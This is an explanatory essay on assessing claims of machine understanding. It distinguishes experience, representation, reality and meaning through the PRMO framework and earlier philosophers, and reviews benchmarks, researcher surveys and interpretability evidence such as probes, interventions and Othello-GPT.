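# Assessing What AI Systems Understand by Separating Experience, Representation, Reality and Meaning

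## The four-part distinction and its origins

When people say that an AI system understands something, they may mean any of several things. An ordinary sentence can show the differences. At lunch, one person tries a spoonful and tells another, "The soup is too hot." The scald on the tongue is a sensation that only the speaker has. The speaker's thought about the soup is a representation, which stands for a state of the soup and could be wrong about it. The temperature of the soup is a fact, and it would be the same if nobody had tasted it. The two people also share a meaning. "Hot" can mean high in temperature or spicy, and "too hot" tells a diner something different from what it tells a cook at the stove. The listener works out the intended meaning from the bowl in front of them. If she thinks the speaker means spicy and passes the yoghurt, the speaker can correct her.

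These four can easily occur separately. A diner whose mouth is still numb from the dentist can read a kitchen thermometer and truthfully say the sentence without feeling a scald. Chilli makes lukewarm soup feel burning hot because capsaicin acts on the same nerve receptor as heat. A pan can boil over in an empty kitchen without anyone feeling, thinking about or mentioning it. A thermometer that lights up the words TOO HOT above 70 degrees has an internal state that follows the temperature, but nobody supposes that it feels anything or is telling anyone anything. So when a machine produces the right sentence at the right moment, that doesn't establish which of the four, if any, lies behind it.

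The dispute is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). In training, software feeds the network a passage such as "the soup is too", compares its probabilities with the word that really came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. This reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the real word. If the probability of "hot" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 1.39. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces what the philosopher Durt describes as a model of the statistical contours of human language use. Developers usually train the network further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of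 its answers, so that it follows instructions. To write, the model picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models also take in images and sound, but training on text alone is enough to raise the problem, since a network can learn much of what people say about hot soup without encountering soup, being able to taste it or sharing a meal with anyone.

### The PRMO framework

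In January 2026, Jelinek, Glauner, Graylin and Qiu proposed a vocabulary for sorting such cases. They divide human subjectivity, roughly what it takes to be someone with a point of view on a world, into four dimensions whose initials give the framework its name: Perception, Representation, Meaning and the Real. Perception is a subject's taking in of its surroundings from a position within them. Representation covers the internal states and symbols that stand for things and can replace them when they are absent. Meaning arises between subjects who attend to a shared object. The Real is the world as it is regardless of what anyone thinks, and the framework adds that this world never fits wholly into concepts. Judging whether a statement about the soup is true requires only the first part of that definition, and "reality" is a better word for that part.

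The distinction is unusual in treating Meaning as a separate category. Jelinek and his co-authors hold that meaning comes about between people and is not contained in representations. On a more familiar view, a representation carries its meaning with it, so whoever has the representation also has the meaning.

The reasoning is easier to follow in *Triple Illusion*, an essay on social media by Jelinek, the framework's lead author. It starts from the fact that people can be mistaken. Two people who disagree need something outside both of them to check their opinions against, and a shared object, such as the bowl at lunch, meets that need. Jelinek argues that data about the two people record only the outward part of the exchange, which is the words, gestures and reactions. A complete transcript of the lunch would include the sentence and the reply, but not the soup needed to check them.

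That is a good argument that people settle meanings together, but a weaker one that none of the meaning is in either person's head afterwards. A woman eating alone can think in English that her soup is too hot, with nobody there to correct her. Someone who holds the PRMO view can reply that her words got their meaning from earlier exchanges with other people, which seems right. But then a history of exchanges can be enough to give words meaning, and it is fair to ask whether a network trained on the written record of millions of exchanges inherits anything from that history.

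According to the framework, today's language models work only at the level of Representation. They manipulate symbols and internal states formed from symbols, but they are not situated in the surroundings those symbols describe, have no contact with the world except through what people have written about it, and are not among the subjects between whom meaning arises. This last claim follows almost directly from the framework's definition of Meaning, so anyone who rejects the definition can reject the claim without disputing any facts about the models. The claim that models do represent things needs evidence, because a model represents soup only if something inside it stands for soup and can be wrong about soup.

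The verdict also depends on what counts as the system. In a separate essay, *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, Jelinek distinguishes a model by itself from a model connected to perception, tools, memory, goals and action. He writes that the connected system starts to build up its own history in a particular setting, and he is willing to call it an artificial subject "in the methodological sense". A chatbot that answers from text and a robot that runs on the same model may therefore deserve different verdicts.

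The January 2026 paper is short and conceptual. It offers a vocabulary but no test or implementation, so someone judging a specific claim about a model can use its four headings but will need to find the tests elsewhere. The four authors worry mainly about a social change in which machines take over more and more of interpreting things and agreeing on what words refer to, until people have little part in it. They call the extreme of this development Synthetic Sociality, a condition in which artificial agents work out coherence and social order mainly among themselves. To counter it, they recommend a design principle called Quadrangulation, which would require such agents to treat the human subject as an indispensable point of reference in any shared context of meaning. They do not consider whether machines become conscious to be the central question.

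### Earlier divisions

Philosophers drew similar distinctions long before computers existed. The table compares four of their schemes with the PRMO headings. The matches are rough, and the gaps, where a scheme has no counterpart to a heading, matter as much as the matches.

| PRMO heading | Kant | Frege | Peirce | Lacan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | sensibility | idea (in part) | no separate place | the Imaginary (in part) |
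| Representation | concepts of the understanding | the word or other sign | sign-vehicle | the Symbolic |
| Meaning | no separate place | sense | interpretant | the Symbolic and the Imaginary together |
| The Real | things in themselves | reference | object | the Real |

The distinction between taking in and thinking comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant held that the mind has a capacity to be affected, sensibility, and a capacity to act of its own accord, the understanding. Sensibility receives intuitions, which are immediate and concern particular things, such as this bowl. The understanding supplies concepts, which are general ("soup", "hot") and relate to things only through other representations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020) explains, knowledge in the full sense requires both. Philosophers have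 disputed whether the two can be separated since Kant's own day. Salomon Maimon in 1790 and G.W.F. Hegel in 1802 attacked the idea of two independent faculties, and interpreters still disagree about whether an intuition can be *of* an object without concepts. Kant's remarks on animals are a problem for those who say it cannot, because he allowed that animals consciously tell objects apart even though he thought they had no intellect. If concepts shape human perception at every level, then Perception and Representation are two aspects of one human achievement, and a machine that has only one of them has no exact human counterpart.

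Kant uses "experience" (*Erfahrung*) to mean the knowledge that results when the understanding connects perceptions with one another under concepts such as cause. He does not mean how something feels, such as the pain of a scald, so a quotation from Kant about the conditions of experience does not show whether a machine feels.

Kant also had a version of the Real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, he argued that space and time are features of how we perceive objects, that the objects we find in them are appearances, and that we know nothing substantive about the things in themselves behind those appearances. This is a stricter limit than the one in PRMO, where the world only fails to fit *wholly* into concepts. The larger difference is that Kant's account of knowledge requires only one suitably equipped mind, with no second person, which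 may be why it is so easy to apply to a machine working alone. Fazi applies it this way in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, arguing that language models perform a synthesis whose unity is structural rather than that of a self, and that they create their own internal representational reality. Representation is central to what the models do in both Fazi's account and the PRMO one, but Fazi uses it to explain how they work, while in the PRMO account it is a limit.

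The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument that meaning is not private to an individual mind. In "On Sense and Reference" (1892), he asked how "the morning star is the evening star" can be informative when both names refer to Venus. He answered that a name has a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. He distinguished both from the idea, the private image or feeling that a word evokes in a particular person. He compared the three to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference. The image inside the telescope is the sense, which shows the moon from only one side but is available to anyone who looks through the eyepiece. The image on the observer's retina is the idea, which nobody else can have.

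Meaning is public in the PRMO framework, as it is for Frege, but for a different reason. Fregean senses exist whether or not two people ever talk, whereas in the PRMO framework meaning depends on exchange. This difference matters for machines because Frege's view does not obviously prevent a solitary system from grasping a sense, though he would have wanted to know what the grasping consisted in.

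Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who made signs a subject of study, comes closer. In a passage quoted in *A Perfusion of Signs*, he wrote that a sign is something that stands "to somebody for something". Every case of signifying has a sign-vehicle, an object and an interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that the sign produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives the example of a molehill on a lawn. The mound is the vehicle and the mole is the object, but the mound signifies a mole only when something interprets it that way. The mound must also have the right causal connection to a mole. Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to their objects into icons, which resemble them, indices, which have a factual connection with them, as steam above the bowl does with heat, and symbols, which work by convention, as the word "hot" does.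 A model trained on text gets almost only symbols.

Peirce's concept of the interpretant makes interpretation part of the sign relation itself, much as PRMO places Meaning outside representation. But Peirce requires only one interpreter, and in his early work the interpretant is another sign, which needs its own interpretant, and so on without end. A language model that answers text with more text seems to produce interpretants in this sense. Peirce did define the interpretant as an effect "upon a person" in a 1908 letter to Victoria Welby, but in the next sentence he called those words a sop to Cerberus, added because he despaired of making his own broader conception understood. His theory therefore offers doubtful support to anyone who wants to reserve meaning for people.

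The capital letter in "the Real" comes from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose use of the term can easily cause confusion. Lacan described psychical life in three registers. The Imaginary is the register of images, both of oneself and of what one takes others to be and to mean. The Symbolic is the register of language, law and custom, which are already in place when a child is born. The Imaginary and the Symbolic *together* make up what people ordinarily call reality, and the Real is what this reality leaves out. For an assessor using these terms, the soup, its temperature and the lunch all belong to reality, not the Real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Lacan* (2013), his earliest uses of the term were close to Kant's things in themselves, but from the seminar of 1959–1960 onwards the Real gained many more associations, including trauma, anxiety,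 death and the meaningless material side of words.

Lacan's division and PRMO both describe dimensions of human subjectivity, and in both, something escapes every description. However, Lacan's Symbolic combines signs with the social order that gives them their force, while PRMO separates these as Representation and Meaning. Asking whether a model's representations match the Real makes no sense if the Real is by definition what no representation captures, and every human would fail that test too. We can determine whether the model's representations match reality in the ordinary sense, which includes objects such as thermometers.

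### Gabriel's fields of sense

Markus Gabriel of the University of Bonn is the living philosopher whose work is most directly relevant to the framework, and the PRMO paper cites his theory of fields of sense. A field of sense is a domain with its own rules about what belongs in it. For Gabriel, to exist is to appear in a field of sense. A unicorn exists in mythology but not in zoology, an example Lüber reports in *Does the world even exist?* (2026), and an equation exists in mathematics but not on a breakfast table. Gabriel's slogan that the world does not exist means that there are many fields but no field that contains them all.

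Jelinek gives this a social reading. In his essay on social media, a field of sense is a domain in which meaning emerges in context and people align their different perspectives around a shared object. Gabriel, by contrast, calls fields of sense "generally unconstructed" in a passage of his book quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fields of Sense*, and he insists in the book that they are not perspectives or horizons. In *Graham Harman interviews Markus Gabriel* (2016), he says that fields of sense would have existed even if no one had ever been there to notice them. In PRMO, meaning arises in a field that people make between them, so the framework uses Gabriel's term for something narrower than his theory describes.

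A nearer source for the social part is Gabriel's later book *Fictions*. He writes there that when one person holds true what another holds false, the real comes in as the third element of a "constitutive triangulation". Donald Davidson had earlier made a similar argument, that two creatures need each other and a common object to have thoughts about anything. Djordjevic, reviewing the book in *The Problem of Fiction* (2025), found the passage so nebulous that it is either empty or banal. That is a little harsh, because the word "constitutive" commits Gabriel to something as strong as the claim that there would be no meaning at all without the possibility of such disagreements. That claim is not banal, unlike the claim that two people who disagree about the soup can check it. However, Gabriel gives little argument for the stronger claim in the lines Djordjevic quotes.

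The framework borrows from Gabriel's New Realism but is also in tension with it. New Realism begins from the thesis that people can know reality as it is, and in the Gulbenkian Foundation's *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), Gabriel says that reality is not closed to thought. In PRMO, the Real never fits wholly into concepts, which sounds more like Lacan. The two views are compatible if "never wholly" means that no description covers everything, because there is no totality of things to describe. Any given fact, such as the temperature of the soup, may still be fully knowable. If "never wholly" means instead that no single fact can be fully known, PRMO contradicts Gabriel.

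Gabriel also no longer shares the spirit of the framework's verdict on machines. He used to hold that a model of thinking does not think, just as a map is not a territory. According to Jelinek, he has withdrawn this claim, arguing that some models are instances of what they model, as a model aircraft is still an aircraft, and now says that language models think without being conscious. He described AI to the Gulbenkian Foundation as a "distributed subjectivity", human subjectivity spread across large networks. Jelinek accepts much of this but argues that Gabriel's new position accounts only for representation, so they can agree that a machine thinks and still disagree about whether it means anything.

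### The questions for an assessor

The order of the letters in PRMO is a poor order of work. It begins with Perception, where the question of experience lies close by and is the hardest to settle, while researchers can examine a network's representations directly. It is also easier to ask what a model's words mean once one knows what the model represents and how well that fits the world. A person judging a claim of machine understanding has these questions to answer, in this order:

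1. What exactly does the claim attribute, and to which system: the network alone, or the network with its cameras, tools and memory?
2. What does the system represent, and does it use those representations in producing its answers?
3. Do the representations answer to reality, or only to what people have written about it?
4. Does the claimed understanding require perception, and does it require experience as well?
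5. Does meaning depend on other people, and if so, on their presence now, on a past history with them, or on a community's continuing use of its words?
6. Do the model's words refer to things in the world?
7. Does the model take part in settling meanings with people, so that each side can correct the other?
8. Can machines settle meanings among themselves, and would these still be meanings if no person had a share in them?

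## Stating exactly what is claimed when a system is said to understand

Suppose a colleague says that "the model understands contracts". She may mean that it can find the termination clause in a lease, predict how a court would read that clause, or grasp what the landlord and tenant meant to agree on. By "the model" she may mean a network on its own or a product that can also search a database of case law. No single test could settle all of these claims, so an assessment has to begin by rewriting the sentence. The new version should name a bearer (the thing that does the understanding), a subject matter, the inputs the bearer receives, and a capacity one could look for, such as predicting, explaining or learning from examples.

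A claim that a system understands something needs to specify its bearer, the system meant. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask "Does S understand T?" and distinguish four things that S could be: a general technique, such as language models as a class; a particular trained network; that network with access to resources while it runs, such as the internet or a person's hints; or the network and its resources taken together as a unit. If somebody coaches GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, through a logic problem, the pair may understand the problem even though GPT-4 doesn't. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, adds that a claim also needs to specify a time. A network can learn during training in a way that it can't once its developers have frozen it. A chatbot that keeps notes between conversations also differs from one that starts each conversation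 afresh.

A claim that a system understands something should also specify the subject matter. Understanding language is different from understanding the world it describes, and Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes some of the confusion about language models to conflating the two. For example, a network could have mastered how English speakers talk about soup and still have a poor model of how soup cools.

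With these parts in place, one can sort the claim under perception or experience, representation, reality or meaning.

### Three claims rewritten

OpenAI has described its base models as able to understand natural language and code (quoted in Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*). Base models are networks that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The claim about code could be restated as: "Given the text of a short, new program, the base network keeps track of the program's variables and uses them to predict the output." This is a claim about representation. The claim about language could be restated as a similar claim about grammar. But someone who takes "understands English" to imply that the network means by English words what English speakers mean is making a claim about meaning, and results on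 computer programs are not evidence for or against that claim.

A doctor might say that a model understands preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment on this case. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. Its leading answer was visual disturbances, which a doctor would also want to know about. The researchers traced the computation and found that the description activated an internal state representing preeclampsia, which then activated the answer. When they suppressed that state, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis, a disorder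 of the bile system. The doctor's claim can therefore be rewritten as "Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a written case of this type, represents preeclampsia and uses that representation to choose the next question." A claim that the connections inside the model match those of the disease is a claim about reality, and it requires medical evidence too.

Third, a user might say of a therapy chatbot, "It understands me." The bearer is presumably the network together with its record of her earlier sessions. If she means that it can predict which situations will make her anxious, the claim concerns representation and reality. If she means that it knows what anxiety is like, the claim concerns experience. If she means that they can work out together what she meant by "I'm fine," and that she can correct the chatbot, the claim concerns meaning. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether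 a system understands anxiety. One points to its internal states, another to its test results, another to its history, and the last to what it does or doesn't feel. The four could agree on all the facts and still argue, because each uses "understands" differently.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

Many claims of machine understanding rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs to illustrate the difficulty. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP returns nothing for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while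 EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres.

Anyone who thinks understanding consists in performance on this test must prefer LOOK-UP, while anyone who thinks it consists in having the right internal structure will prefer EQUATION and treat the score as indirect evidence. Someone who holds the performance view can still favour EQUATION by counting answers for times outside the table, but only by admitting that the scores of 83 and 76 didn't measure the ability that mattered.

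BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came close to human scores on a test that involves picking the statement that fits an argument. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) recount in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that researchers noticed the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than chance. The original score was equally consistent with BERT representing the arguments and with BERT spotting particular words.

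Low scores are no easier to interpret. In one test of whether a child can follow other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that when a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which could pass the original test, failed many such variants, answering as if the person still couldn't see the popcorn. A later team found that many of these errors went away once the text spelled out what transparency implies, so part of the problem was a failure to work out what the person could see, rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

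Exams designed for people also rely on assumptions about whoever takes them. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. When a law graduate does that, the examiners can assume things the exam doesn't test, such as some experience of real disputes and an ability to apply a rule to facts in unfamiliar wording. For a network with the same score, each of these needs separate evidence.

### How divided researchers have been

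Loose claims that a system "understands" do more harm because experts do not use the word in one sense. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies and builds language software, whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. The figure was 67 per cent for models that also take in images or other data. Americans were about twice as likely to agree as Europeans (61 against 31 per cent), and only 36 per cent of respondents thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. The reported results cover the 327 respondents who had recently published in the field. Mitchell and Krakauer incorrectly attribute the split to all 480 people who completed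 the survey.

The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer by whatever definition they thought the field should use, so one person's yes may be compatible with another's no. Mitchell and Krakauer report an argument that a model can't understand the word "tickle" because it has never felt one, and an opposing argument that meaning arises from the relations among concepts, which a model could learn from text. The first argument is about experience and the second is about meaning, and a model could learn how "tickle" relates to other concepts without ever feeling a tickle. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces disputes of this kind to old disagreements over what language and cognition are.

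A newer survey seems to show a shift. Højer and colleagues questioned 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only about a third listed understanding among the things that current language systems lack, which Højer and colleagues see as a change since 2022. The comparison is shaky because the earlier question was about what some model could do in principle, while the later one was about existing systems. Respondents who left a box unticked also didn't necessarily think that the systems have that property. About 47 per cent left embodiment unticked, and they presumably didn't think that ChatGPT had a body. In the same survey, only 29 per cent called current systems intelligent, and 62 per cent thought that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Both surveys predate the models now in use, so neither is a guide to present opinion.

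### The three camps and the argument from trust

Queloz and Beckmann sort the participants in this debate into three camps. Anthropomorphisers apply words like "understand" to models much as they would to people. Deflationists want to describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as pattern matching. Indifferentists think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann disagree with all three camps, and their main argument against the last two starts from trust.

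Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who must decide how far to rely on a model's unexpected diagnosis of a puzzling patient. How the model arrived at the diagnosis therefore matters to her. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help, because that is equally true when the diagnosis is right and when it is absurd. If she thinks in terms of pattern matching, she still has to separate patterns that follow the causes of disease from patterns that only follow the wording of medical texts. The model's record isn't enough either. A model can score 95 per cent while relying heavily on superficial cues, and to pick out the past cases that resemble this one, she would need to know which disease the patient has, which is what she asked the model. She therefore has to ask whether something inside the model, which persists from case to case, follows the structure of the disease. Queloz and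 Beckmann argue that by asking this she brings back the distinction between understanding and parroting, even if she avoids the word "understanding".

A deflationist can answer that the doctor can often check the diagnosis instead of the model. If the diagnosis implies protein in the urine, a cheap test will show whether it is there, and she can rely on that result. This doesn't help when checking is slow or dangerous, but it does mean that we need a concept of understanding in fewer cases than the argument suggests.

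A deflationist can also point out that people judge the insides of instruments without talking about minds or understanding. An engineer who opens a thermometer to see whether it will stay accurate at minus 40 degrees is looking for something that persists from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the doctor wants much more than accuracy. She wants to know whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, would change in the right way if the facts were different, and extend to new cases, all of which philosophers discuss under the name of understanding. That is a fair reply, but the ordinary word also suggests that whoever understands is aware of something, means something by their words and, on some views, has to answer for them. Queloz and Beckmann themselves propose to drop some of what the word ordinarily implies, so the disagreement is over how much one can drop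 before a new word would be clearer.

A weaker deflationist reply is that a network trained only to predict the next word can't do more than recall patterns. Keller and Eisenmann argue that this reply rests on misconceptions about what optimisation can produce, and the preeclampsia experiment is hard to reconcile with it.

The argument from trust shows that practitioners need some such distinction, but only one concerning representation and reality. A doctor could have excellent reasons to trust a system's diagnosis even if the system feels nothing and means nothing by it.

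### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann argue against anthropomorphising language models. The everyday concept of understanding, they say, assumes that a person's various abilities in a subject come from a single grasp of it, so a teacher expects a pupil who can explain long division to be able to do it and to spot mistakes in someone else's work. This assumption fails for language models. A model computes in a series of layers, each with many small mechanisms running in parallel. Each mechanism reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its own contribution, and no central mechanism reconciles the contributions. Some mechanisms are sound and others are crude. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, and compare the model to a jury in which a new panel arrives each morning, reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds more, until the last panel has to announce a single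 verdict.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. But if someone asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying, which isn't the method it used. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" when completing a poem, and then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. A teacher who heard only the explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model could complete the poem.

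A model's failure at a task is also a poor guide to what it understands. In one experiment on matching brackets, unreliable mechanisms were outweighing reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who find a sound mechanism inside a model may be wrong to conclude that the model is guessing when that mechanism is idle, because a different one may have taken over. When one team searched GPT-2, a model from 2019, twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task, it found several sets with little overlap. Finding a crude shortcut is not enough reason to dismiss a model either. The estimate of 92 is a crude shortcut, and the model's correct answer depends on it.

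Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding case by case. They say a model understands what it is doing when it has internal machinery that matches the relevant structure of the subject, the case activates that machinery correctly, and the machinery controls the output. A claim that a model understands a whole subject must also state its scope, including whether the model has room to write out intermediate steps. They distinguish the depth of an understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of the machinery, from its hold, which is how reliably the machinery is activated and controls the output. Deep understanding with a weak hold can look the same from outside as shallow understanding with a firm hold. Freeborn describes a related pattern, fractured understanding, in which a network is reliable in some areas but has not unified them under a few principles.

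People's abilities are less unified than the contrast with models suggests, as Queloz and Beckmann admit. Many people are sure they understand a familiar device until someone asks them to explain it. Most of the evidence also comes from small or older models, so researchers still need to test how far the largest current models can have one of these abilities without the others. Until then, a claim about understanding should name one capacity at a time. For example, evidence that a model explains contract law well should be used only to support a claim about its ability to explain.

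### Using a map and making one

Wu reaches a similar restriction without assuming that the machine's internals are messy. Two systems have the same accurate map of six places, stored as a table of which places connect directly. Both run the same search procedure, which spreads outwards from the starting place one step at a time and so always finds a shortest route. They give the same answers to every question about whether two places connect directly, whether one can be reached from the other, and which route is shortest. The mapmaker may never have thought of some of these routes, so the systems are doing more than repeating stored answers.

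Six places allow fifteen possible connections (6 × 5 ÷ 2). Suppose both systems receive reports on all fifteen for a different environment. One enters them in a new table and can then find routes there. The other keeps its old table and still reasons about it without error. No question about the old map, however hard, could have revealed this difference.

Wu claims only that using a map well doesn't guarantee an ability to make one, not that real models can't learn new maps, so the example holds even if Wu built the second system to fail. A car's navigation system, for instance, can find a route that nobody has driven but may have no way of surveying a street. In people, we can often infer one ability from the other because much is known about how people learn. To make the same inference about a machine, we need an independent reason to expect the two abilities to go together, and polyphony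 is a reason to doubt that they do.

Wu also notes that a system may correctly apply any rule stated in full, such as "a device qualifies if it has a charge and either a trigger or a gate", but be unable to work out the rule from labelled examples. In Wu's illustration, six well-chosen devices of the sixteen possible are enough to pick out the right rule from six candidates, so a system shown those six has enough information to find the rule, even if it fails. The table below paraphrases Wu's list of what each kind of evidence justifies claiming.

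| What the evidence establishes | What one may then claim | What needs further support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An internal state follows its target across different presentations and affects the output | The system recognises the target across those variations | It can learn new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| The system applies a rule or structure by a procedure known to be correct | It can classify and infer throughout that procedure's domain, including untested cases | It can discover or rebuild the rule or structure |
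| It repeatedly acquires rules from full statements of them | It can learn by being told | It can learn from examples |
| It repeatedly acquires rules from sufficient observations | It can learn from observations, within the range of cases supported | It can choose for itself what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it acquired across stated interruptions | It retains things under those conditions | It can accumulate knowledge for longer or more widely |

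A system can satisfy one row without satisfying another. For example, one system could keep a map for years that it could never have made, while another could make good maps but lose them whenever someone clears its memory.

Wu applies the table to evidence from an earlier paper by Beckmann and Queloz, who also made the polyphony argument. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research on models' inner workings makes it increasingly untenable to say that models merely imitate. It distinguishes understanding of concepts, of the state of the world and of principles. For concepts, one piece of evidence is an internal state that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and that changes a model's output when researchers amplify it. By Wu's table, this supports a claim that the model recognises the bridge across those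 presentations, but it doesn't show that the model could learn to recognise an unfamiliar landmark.

For principles, they discuss a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, and researchers worked out the procedure it used to add the rest. Because they know the procedure, they can credit the network with the ability to add pairs that nobody has tried, but not with the ability to identify another operation from a few examples. Wu reaches a similar conclusion about Othello-GPT, a network whose internal states track the pieces on an Othello board.

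Beckmann and Queloz call the adding network's grasp of its principle crystallized, and contrast it with fluid understanding, which would involve identifying a new principle on the spot. They look for evidence of fluid understanding in ARC, a set of puzzles that give a few pairs of inputs and outputs and require the output for a new input. In one approach, a language model helps generate many candidate programs, and other software runs each one on the examples and keeps those that fit. Nobody states the rule in advance, so success is evidence of learning from examples. Wu credits the model, the search and the checking together, so it would be wrong to say that "the model" worked out the rule.

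## Testing what a system represents

Engineers often call any pattern of activity inside a neural network a "representation". By that definition, a model represents soup whenever it processes the word "soup", so there is little point in testing whether it does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this definition counts every causal step between a network's input and output as a representation.

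Many things carry information without representing anything. Tree rings, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them. A bimetallic strip, the example in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), bends as the temperature changes. The philosopher William Ramsey asks what we gain in such cases by calling the state a representation instead of a reliable cause. We gain very little with the strip, unless the system it belongs to uses the bend as a stand-in for temperature.

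### What counts as a representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to represent a feature of the input. The activations must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the feature.

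Information has a standard measure. The entropy H of a feature Z is the average surprise at learning its value. The activations h carry information about Z to the extent that knowing them reduces this surprise:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Suppose the feature is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the two are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If someone who knows the activations still has 0.2 bits of uncertainty on average, the activations carry 0.8 bits of information about the feature.

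A network uses information if its output would get worse without it. In Harding's example, "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". If BERT relies on an internal record of which nouns are singular, erasing that record should leave the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and damaging that structure would spoil the answer too. Changing the record from singular to plural is therefore a better test than erasing it, because accidental damage is unlikely to make BERT favour "wave".

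Some explanations of a network's mistakes assume that its representations can be wrong. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if BERT has an internal state that can mark a noun as a verb. Yetman doesn't require that representations can be wrong, arguing that wrong representations don't by themselves explain failure. A driver who keeps to the highways can cross Toronto with a map that has every other street wrong, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman is right about what explains failure, but the condition requires only that error be possible, and the first driver's map is wrong about the side streets. Without that condition, "represents" would again mean little more than "is caused by".

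Yetman also requires a representation to support a range of behaviour. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. If it only helped with the walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, we couldn't distinguish it from a memorised route.

### Probes, interventions and transfer

A probe, the weakest of the usual tests, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each with the right answer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Success shows that the activations contain the information, and the probe's average error sets a lower limit on how much they contain, but neither shows that the network uses it.

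Interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the supposed representation were there. If they make a true internal record false, and the output then goes wrong in exactly the way they would expect from the false record, they have evidence that the network uses the record and that the record can be wrong.

Transfer is the most demanding test. Researchers change the task and check whether the same internal states still do their job. A state that only works as a cue for one task will probably fail, while a genuine stand-in for the feature should be useful wherever the feature matters. (What a network would go on to learn from new data is a separate matter, which researchers study with a method called the inductive bias probe.)

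### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can alter many squares, so knowing which moves are legal requires keeping track of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with the same general design as GPT-2 on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves. The data contained no rules and no picture of the board. The network had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its only task was to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training, compared with 93 per cent before.

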